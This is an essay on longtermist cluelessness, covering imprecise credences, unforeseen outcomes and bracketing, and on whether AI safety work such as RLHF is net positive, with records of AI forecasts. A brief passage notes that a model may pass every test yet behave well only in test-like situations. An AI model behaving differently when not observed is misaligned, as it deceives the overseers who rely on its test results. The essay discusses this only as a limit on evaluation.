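Greaves suggests that in complex cases a reasonable person may have *imprecise credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as a range of probabilities rather than a single number. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen used this idea to argue that people who care impartially about all consequences can't say whether a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children.

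Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put numbers on his case. The nets are worth 10 units to a child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. The future is worth 50, or −100 if the world runs out of resources. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the expected total is

1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6.

If the donor pays for the nets, the chance is *q*, and the expected total is 60 − 150*q*. Suppose the evidence allows any value of *q* from 20% to 80%. The total then runs from +30 down to −60, and the nets are better only if *q* is below 36%. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%. But then the nets could never be better for future people than the wish, which isn't the case they describe. Starting at 20% fixes this.)

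If the nets were worth 15 instead of 10, the totals would run from +35 to −55, and the donor would still have no answer. But if the evidence limited *q* to between 20% and 35%, the nets would be better throughout the range. Vague probabilities therefore leave the donor clueless only if their range includes the point where the answer changes.

Greaves considers what someone with imprecise credences may do. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another option is better on every probability in the range, so the donor may choose either charity. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any probability in the range, so both donations are wrong. She prefers a third rule, on which it is indeterminate whether either donation is permissible. She thinks the indeterminacy best explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable, unlike a choice between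 two options we know are equally good.

Many people would reply that rational agents must have precise probabilities anyway. They can settle on a best guess for *q*, and the sign of the difference follows. Greaves says this reply may turn out to be correct, and Tarsney's model uses precise probabilities throughout. The practical argument for it is that people have to act, and a best guess can contain information even if it feels arbitrary. In 1997 Tetlock's specialists may have felt unsure whether to give Pakistan a 60% or an 80% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, but their forecasts still had skill.

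Kollin and colleagues answer that in cases like Mogensen's a precise probability is arbitrary and doesn't represent what the person believes. If one donor settles on 35% and another on 37%, they should give to different charities, though neither can point to evidence that the other has missed. Precise probabilities always produce a decision, but the decision may reflect only the number the donor picked, so a donor can reach one without knowing whether the distant effect is good or bad.

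Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a treatment of the problem that does not depend on imprecise credences (ranges of probabilities), and maintains that orthodox theories of belief and decision still can't handle it. Rejecting imprecise credences may therefore not solve the problem.

Greaves considers whether donors who feel clueless are worrying too much. Choosing a career, having a child and going to war all satisfy her three conditions, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. But people who choose a career or decide to have a child can look at how similar choices worked out for others and can often change course if things go badly, neither of which is possible for effects in the year 3000.

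### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that the donor has a complete list of what might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, has argued that this assumption is longtermism's weakest point. We are unaware of many ways the distant future could turn out, and one of them could reverse our judgement of an action.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss the same worry by imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have concluded that the best way to help the far future was to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. The benefits of science would probably not have occurred to them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational choice depends on what people can know when they make it, and that failing to think of a possibility is much like lacking other information. They also suggest adding a *catch-all*, a single entry for everything we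 haven't thought of, with its own probability and value.

The difficulty is choosing a value for the outcomes no one has thought of. Suppose the outcomes a donor can think of have an expected value of +3, and there is a 20% chance that something else happens. If the value of that other outcome is between −10 and +10, the expected total runs from +0.4 to +4.4, and the action is still good. If the known outcomes stay the same but the other outcome's value could be anywhere from −20 to +20, the expected total runs from −1.6 to +6.4, and its sign is unsettled.

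We can't set the value to zero by assuming that unknown good and bad effects cancel, because the symmetry in the old lady's case doesn't hold here. Past technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which suggests that unknown effects tend to be bad. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case the possibilities they have missed would more often favour action. We have no obvious way to weigh these different reasons against each other.

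A better approach is to look at similar past decisions and see how their unforeseen effects turned out. This could work for a new drug or dam, because there have been many of both. But there is no comparable set of actions whose effects over ten thousand years we know. DiGiovanni also argues that our intuitions about such effects may be systematically wrong, not just noisy. If so, averaging many people's guesses won't correct them, because it removes only the errors that people don't share.

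This argument is strongest against detailed plans with many steps, each of which could have unexpected results. It is much weaker as a general rule, because if the mere possibility that we missed something always made the range of values for the catch-all wide enough to change the sign, no evidence about the distant future could count, however good. The argument therefore depends on how wide that range should be, and neither side has a principled way to decide.

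### Extinction as the clear case

Longtermists can answer that some outcomes are so extreme that we know their sign. Greaves and colleagues think it is plausibly better for humanity to survive than to die out soon, so we can expect actions that reduce the risk of extinction to improve the future.

Greaves and colleagues admit that this depends on one's moral view. Some people care about making lives good but not about creating good lives, and others give bad lives more weight than good ones. People with either view might not think extinction would be terrible. Greaves and colleagues advise them to work on other lasting outcomes, such as a warmer climate or the values of future AI systems. But work on these outcomes can also change the chance of extinction. For example, a climate policy that makes wars between nuclear powers less likely also makes human survival more likely. Someone who can't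 tell whether survival is good still has to consider that side effect when judging the policy.

Kollin and colleagues argue that even if we know the value of outcomes like extinction, that is not enough to know the value of our actions. They borrow examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting stocks of nuclear weapons might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens might help someone build a biological weapon. Even warnings about catastrophic risks might give malicious people ideas.

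The sign of an action's effect therefore depends both on whether survival is good and on whether the action promotes it. Suppose a donor is 80% sure of the first and 70% sure of the second, that the stakes are equally large either way, and that the two questions are independent. Compared with an action that the donor was certain about, this one has an expected value of

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24.

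It is worth about a quarter as much, but it is clearly positive. To reject this, a sceptic has to argue that the evidence doesn't support a figure as definite as 70%. If any figure from 40% to 80% were reasonable, the second bracket would range from −0.2 to +0.6, and the sign would be unsettled again.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for longtermism, though they say this is less clear than the case with precise probabilities. Kollin and colleagues call that confidence unjustified. The answer probably differs between projects. It is hard to believe that finding dangerous asteroids raises the risk of extinction, although a country that learned to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Research on dangerous viruses gives people the means to cause a pandemic as well as to stop one, so the range of plausible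 probabilities that it lowers the risk of extinction might well include 50%.

Longtermists also appeal to *option value*, the benefit of keeping choices open until people know more. Extinction is irreversible, while survivors could learn whether their future was going well and change it if it wasn't. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that people in a bad future have a chance *s* of noticing and ending the harm, which makes it worth 0. The expected value of survival is then

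0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 × (1 − s) = 50s,

which is positive if there is any chance at all that they would succeed. Someone who has no idea whether the future will be good could still have a reason to protect it.

This result relies on equal odds. If the future has a 60% chance of being bad, survival is worth 60*s* − 20, which is positive only if *s* is above a third. But a future could be bad because cruel or indifferent rulers control it, and *s* may then be low. The donor must also choose an action that does keep options open, and Friederich worries that such actions may backfire. Paying for more research or saving money for later has the same difficulty, since it does good only if people do more good than harm with the knowledge or the money.

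### Setting aside what we can't judge

If we can't tell whether nets will help or harm future people, but we can tell that they will save a child, common sense suggests giving the nets. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this into a rule called *bracketing*. The simpler version, *bottom-up* bracketing, sets aside every person for whom we can't say which option is better and adds up the effects on everyone else. In Mogensen's case, it sets aside future people, leaving nets worth 10 to one child and a wish worth 1 to another, so the donor should buy the nets.

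This version can go badly wrong. Suppose a donor must choose between two programmes that affect Anna, Ben and Cara, and has no idea how likely it is to rain:

| | Anna | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programme A, rain** | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| **Programme A, no rain** | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| **Programme B, rain** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Programme B, no rain** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The donor can't tell which programme is better for Ben or for Cara, because in both cases it depends on the rain. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor sets them both aside and chooses A for Anna's sake. But B does more good in total whether or not it rains.

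Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down* bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom we can compare the options. Here the largest group is all three people, and B is better for them as a group. In Mogensen's case, the largest group is the two children living now, so this version also favours the nets. If different options are better for different largest groups, it gives no answer.

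Even when bracketing works, it can give strange results. In Mogensen's case, the nets could be anywhere from 15 units better for future people than the wish to 75 units worse. The donor decides on a difference of 9 units between two children and ignores an effect that could be eight times as large. The philosopher Brian Hedden has made a similar criticism of a related principle. He argues that when we can't compare two options for some people, the reasons are not evenly balanced, so a small clear reason elsewhere need not settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes uncertain effects must count in the weighing, which bracketing denies.

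Bracketed comparisons can also form a cycle, with one option beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Someone who follows these rankings step by step might end up with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first excluding any plan that leads to such a loss. They also treat the rankings as advice about what to choose, not as claims about which option is better. But they concede that their rule may not always recommend gathering information when it should. This is a serious gap, since someone who can't judge an effect would often do best to find out more about it.

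The result also depends on how we divide up the consequences. If we divide them by person, a child saved by the nets counts separately, and the nets are the better option. But saving a child changes who is born later, so the options don't affect the same people. Kollin and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the world into regions of space and time instead. The child then shares a region with neighbours who may gain or lose from a larger population. If their possible losses exceed the child's gain, we can't say which option is better for that region either.

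*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops a response to cluelessness centred on individual people. This approach would keep the child's benefit separate, but it needs a moral reason for dividing the world by person, other than that doing so gives the answer most people want.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future, because we are generally more clueless about how our actions affect distant people. But the rule applies in the same way whenever people live. A donor would have to set aside a villager alive today if nobody could say whether a project would help or harm them. If there were good evidence that finding an asteroid would help the people of the year 3000, those people would count as much as anyone alive now.

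## What this means for claims that AI safety work is net positive

Finding an asteroid changes little except the chance that it hits us. AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control, can change much more, because the companies that build AI can use the results in their products. People who do or fund this research often say that it is *net positive*, meaning that it does more good than harm once we count all its effects. That claim has four parts, and we would learn at very different times whether each is true:

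| Claim | When we could know | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The work does what its authors intend | Months | Tests and experiments |
| Developers adopt it, and side effects don't cancel the benefit | Years | Adoption is easy to see, side effects are disputed |
| It lowers the chance of a catastrophe | Decades | Forecasts that nobody can score yet |
| The future it protects is better than the alternative | Perhaps never | Moral arguments, but no track record |

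A safety technique that doesn't work usually just wastes money, though it can also do harm by making people trust an unsafe system. One that works may still do more harm than good if it makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. If the future it protects is worse than the alternative, the work does more harm the better it succeeds. Researchers can test within months whether a technique works, but the answer mostly affects how much good the work could do. Whether the work is net positive therefore depends mainly on whether it speeds up dangerous systems and whether it protects a better future, which researchers can't test soon.

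Even the quick tests have limits. Experts tend to overestimate effects before a trial, but an experiment can show whether a training method makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often. It is harder to show that a model is *aligned*, meaning it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong. A model that passes every test may be safe, or it may behave well only in situations that resemble tests.

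### How well people have forecast AI over one to five years

To judge whether safety work will lower the chance of a catastrophe decades from now, we need some idea of how AI will develop. People have made scored forecasts of this over shorter periods. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. On four questions about AI, both groups had given a low probability to what happened:

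| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people expected too much of green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities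 that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI in an earlier experiment, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked their forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

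People who followed AI closely did much better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025:

| | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
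| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks, the median forecast was off by an average of about 10 percentage points. A forecast of "no change" would have been off by about 30, even counting the jump from OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents may not have known about. But respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Claims about safety work depend on what AI does in the world, and respondents predicted that less well than test scores.

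Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses humans at nearly everything within about three years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

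The 65% is an average across categories. The scores for individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The group prefers the 65% figure. The group also had trouble measuring the present. One grader, replying to a review on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that the score for how much AI speeds up AI research was so low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

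The longest-range AI forecast to attract much praise is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in 2021 for the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it almost entirely right, with a few exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't come. But another co-author of *AI 2027* wrote that review, and people remember the scenario because it did well. Nobody has scored all the AI forecasts people made in 2021. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises an expert panel's view that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be now. Bold forecasts have failed too, such as Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks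 as mostly false.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* asked experts to predict the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

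The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast may still prove close, but most of the increase experts expected over eight months came within three weeks.

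Forecasts of more distant milestones have kept moving earlier. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the first survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042. If forecasters make good use of what they know, their next revision should be as likely to go one way as the other. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that they were updating too slowly, though three is a small number and the respondents changed between surveys. The date also depends heavily on wording, and was 2098 when the latest survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task.

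### Whether better forecasters see more danger

If the people who forecast AI most accurately over three years agreed about the long-run danger, we would have some reason to trust their view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

This doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart and few of the questions were about AI. More questions will have answers in 2030, including some about AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In a similar comparison by Epoch AI, the people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

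We therefore can't yet use near-term scores to decide which estimates of the danger to believe, and the estimates differ widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while experts give a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance that it will by 2050. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier the median was 5%. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so not all of the difference between them is disagreement.

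The wording of a survey can hide what people believe. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one question in the institute's panel survey mixed beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about the panel's accuracy, so readers should not have treated the answers as plain probabilities of progress. The institute changed the wording in its documents but maintains that its main findings stand.

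The size of the risk from AI limits how much good a safety project can do. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points removes 1/20 of it if it is 2%, but only 1/250 if it is 25%. Someone who believes the risk is 2% should be much more doubtful that a single project could achieve this.

### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

Critics of safety work most often say that it speeds up AI. The example they have debated most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

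Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release at the end of 2022 set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that researchers had to try the basic method before they could work on harder ones or learn where it fails. More ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

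He also argued that the harm was small. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment would, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano replied that if total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, an extra $10 billion might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks overall. The critic thought the money would go more directly into the most advanced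 AI than other investment did, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

In 2022 OpenAI released two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. The critic pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became aggressive with users, as a product that failed without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, and that its access to web search gave users more ways to manipulate it. OpenAI may also have trained its two models on different data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

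Even a clean comparison of two models would not show what the industry would have done without RLHF. Christiano thinks he and the critic disagree about such questions in general, because he gives more weight to underlying forces and the critic gives more to chance. Their dispute resembles the question of whether biologists would have discovered natural selection without Darwin, except that in Darwin's case we have Wallace's essay as evidence.

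Another commenter argued that RLHF research couldn't have done good, because either others would have developed it anyway and the safety researchers achieved nothing, or others wouldn't have and the researchers sped up AI. This argument fails because it ignores timing and benefits. If safety researchers develop a method three years before companies need it, they may have three more years to study its flaws while bringing products forward by only a few days. As Christiano replied, the harm "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects".

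But the head start helped less than Christiano had hoped. Although he knew the research as well as anyone, he misjudged when it would be useful. He had expected the follow-up work on debate to produce interesting results with much smaller models, and he says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He had also expected to finish the first stages in well under half the time they took.

People also disagree about whether speeding up AI is bad. Christiano argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. A commenter replied that it would be better if everyone agreed not to rush. Who is right depends on what companies and governments would do with the extra time.

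### When a side effect cancels the benefit

Suppose that a safety project cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but that with probability *q* it also hastens the deployment of dangerous systems and adds 0.5 points. The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

−0.1 + 0.5*q*.

This is zero when *q* is 20%. At 10%, the project lowers the risk by 0.05 points, and at 30% it raises the risk by the same amount. In general, the project is net negative once *q* exceeds the reduction divided by the added risk. The table gives this break-even value of *q* for other figures:

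| Reduction in risk | Side effect adds 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 points | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 points | 100% | 40% | 20% |

If both sizes are uncertain by a factor of about two, the break-even value could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, so even a perfect estimate of *q* might not tell us whether the project is net positive. The calculation also assumes the project works. If it has only a 50% chance of working but would hasten deployment either way, the expected reduction falls to 0.05 points and the break-even value falls from 20% to 10%.

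Doubt about whether the future will be good does not change the 20% threshold, but it can reverse the conclusion. Someone who thinks humanity's survival would probably be bad would want the project only if *q* were above 20%.

### Can anyone estimate the probability that well?

The simplest way to estimate *q* would be to count how many past safety projects hastened deployment. To estimate a frequency near 20% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, we would need about 256 comparable projects whose effects we knew. With ten projects, the standard error would be about 13 points. People have examined RLHF more closely than most safety projects, but those who know it best still disagree about its effect.

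Experienced forecasters might do better than a count, as Tetlock's nuclear specialists did with very few past cases. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. If a decision had depended on whether the probability was above 20%, the two groups would have given opposite advice. Estimating *q* is also harder than forecasting those outcomes, because it requires judging what difference a project would make.

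AI systems now forecast about as well as people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Two years earlier the gap was 11.3 points.

Estimating *q* requires a different skill, conditional forecasting, which means judging how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts think the systems are still worse at conditional forecasting than the best human forecasters.

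Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because it doesn't separate causation from correlation. For example, companies that adopt a new safety method may deploy their models sooner than others because they were already ahead. A conditional forecast would then link adoption with early deployment even if the method had no effect on speed.

We could ask instead how many weeks sooner a project makes dangerous systems arrive. Suppose, only for illustration, that each year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk, so each week adds about 0.02. A project that cuts the risk by 0.1 points then breaks even at about five weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT would add 0.02 to 0.08 points, and the critic's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would add 0.15 to 0.31. If RLHF caused half of the speed-up the critic estimates, the range would be four to eight weeks, which includes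 the break-even point. On these assumptions, two well-informed people could agree about a project's benefit and still disagree about whether it was net positive, because their estimates of the speed-up differ by a few weeks.

Projects with little commercial use are easier to judge. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons does not make the model more attractive to customers. The test might still speed up deployment by reassuring regulators, but if every reasonable estimate of *q* is below the break-even value, we don't need a precise figure. RLHF is much harder to judge because training a model to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell.

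### Researchers who call the sign clear, and researchers who call it unknowable

Christiano concludes that early RLHF research had significant value, though he does not think that RLHF research is automatically net positive. The commenter called it neutral or harmful. Both treat whether the research did more good than harm as something people can estimate from ordinary evidence, such as comparisons of models, investment figures, and judgements about what other researchers would have done. Christiano says that details of particular cases could overturn his view that safety research speeds up AI only a little, and he asks critics who worry about hidden dangers from RLHF for clearer arguments or direct experiments.

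Kollin and colleagues, by contrast, would say that nobody knows whether the work is net positive or net negative if the evidence allows any value of *q* from 10% to 30%, because the break-even point is 20%. To know which, they would need evidence that ruled out every value on one side of 20%. DiGiovanni would add that people may have missed an effect larger than any they have listed. Schwitzgebel goes furthest, doubting that we can tell whether even preventing extinction would be good for the very distant future.

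The dispute about RLHF gives the sceptics some support. The participants had inside knowledge and several public comparisons, and they were discussing effects from the previous few years, yet their estimates of the speed-up still differed severalfold. But they did narrow their disagreement. Christiano first called the critic's $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, then accepted it as a small share of a much larger total after the critic explained what it included. If no evidence could bear on whether the work was net positive, that exchange should not have moved either of them.

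If we can't know whether AI safety work is net positive, its critics can't know that it does more harm than good either, and a donor who can't tell whether to fund it has no reason to oppose it. A donor who accepts rough estimates should expect the net effect to differ between projects, because some speed up AI much more than others.

### Speeding up or slowing down economic growth

Some longtermists want to speed up economic growth, while others worry that faster growth brings dangerous technology sooner. The same four questions apply. Economists can learn within years whether a policy raises output, though ordinary recessions and recoveries may obscure the effect. Governments often adopt such policies, and the side effects, such as more emissions, take longer to measure. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of how AI will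 affect the American economy, but we could know how fast the economy will grow without knowing whether faster growth is safer.

Whether faster growth makes catastrophe less likely depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year until it is rich enough to protect itself, which would take 100 years at the present rate of growth. If growth were 10% faster, the dangerous period would last about 91 years and the total risk would fall by nearly a percentage point. But if each new invention brings its own danger, faster growth brings the same dangers sooner without reducing them. If people also need a fixed number of years to develop safeguards for each invention, faster growth increases the risk, because more inventions will be in use without safeguards at any one time.

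*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) studies a version of this problem, in which faster science brings benefits but may also make biological catastrophes more likely. It takes its estimates of that danger from the 2022 tournament, which it treats as the best source available. It also warns that superforecasters and specialists disagreed substantially. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the questions that now have answers, so the later scoring doesn't help us choose between them.

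It is just as hard here as it is for AI safety to tell whether a richer distant future would be better. Slowing growth would reverse the sign of each of these effects, so someone who can't tell whether faster growth is good can't tell whether slower growth is good either.
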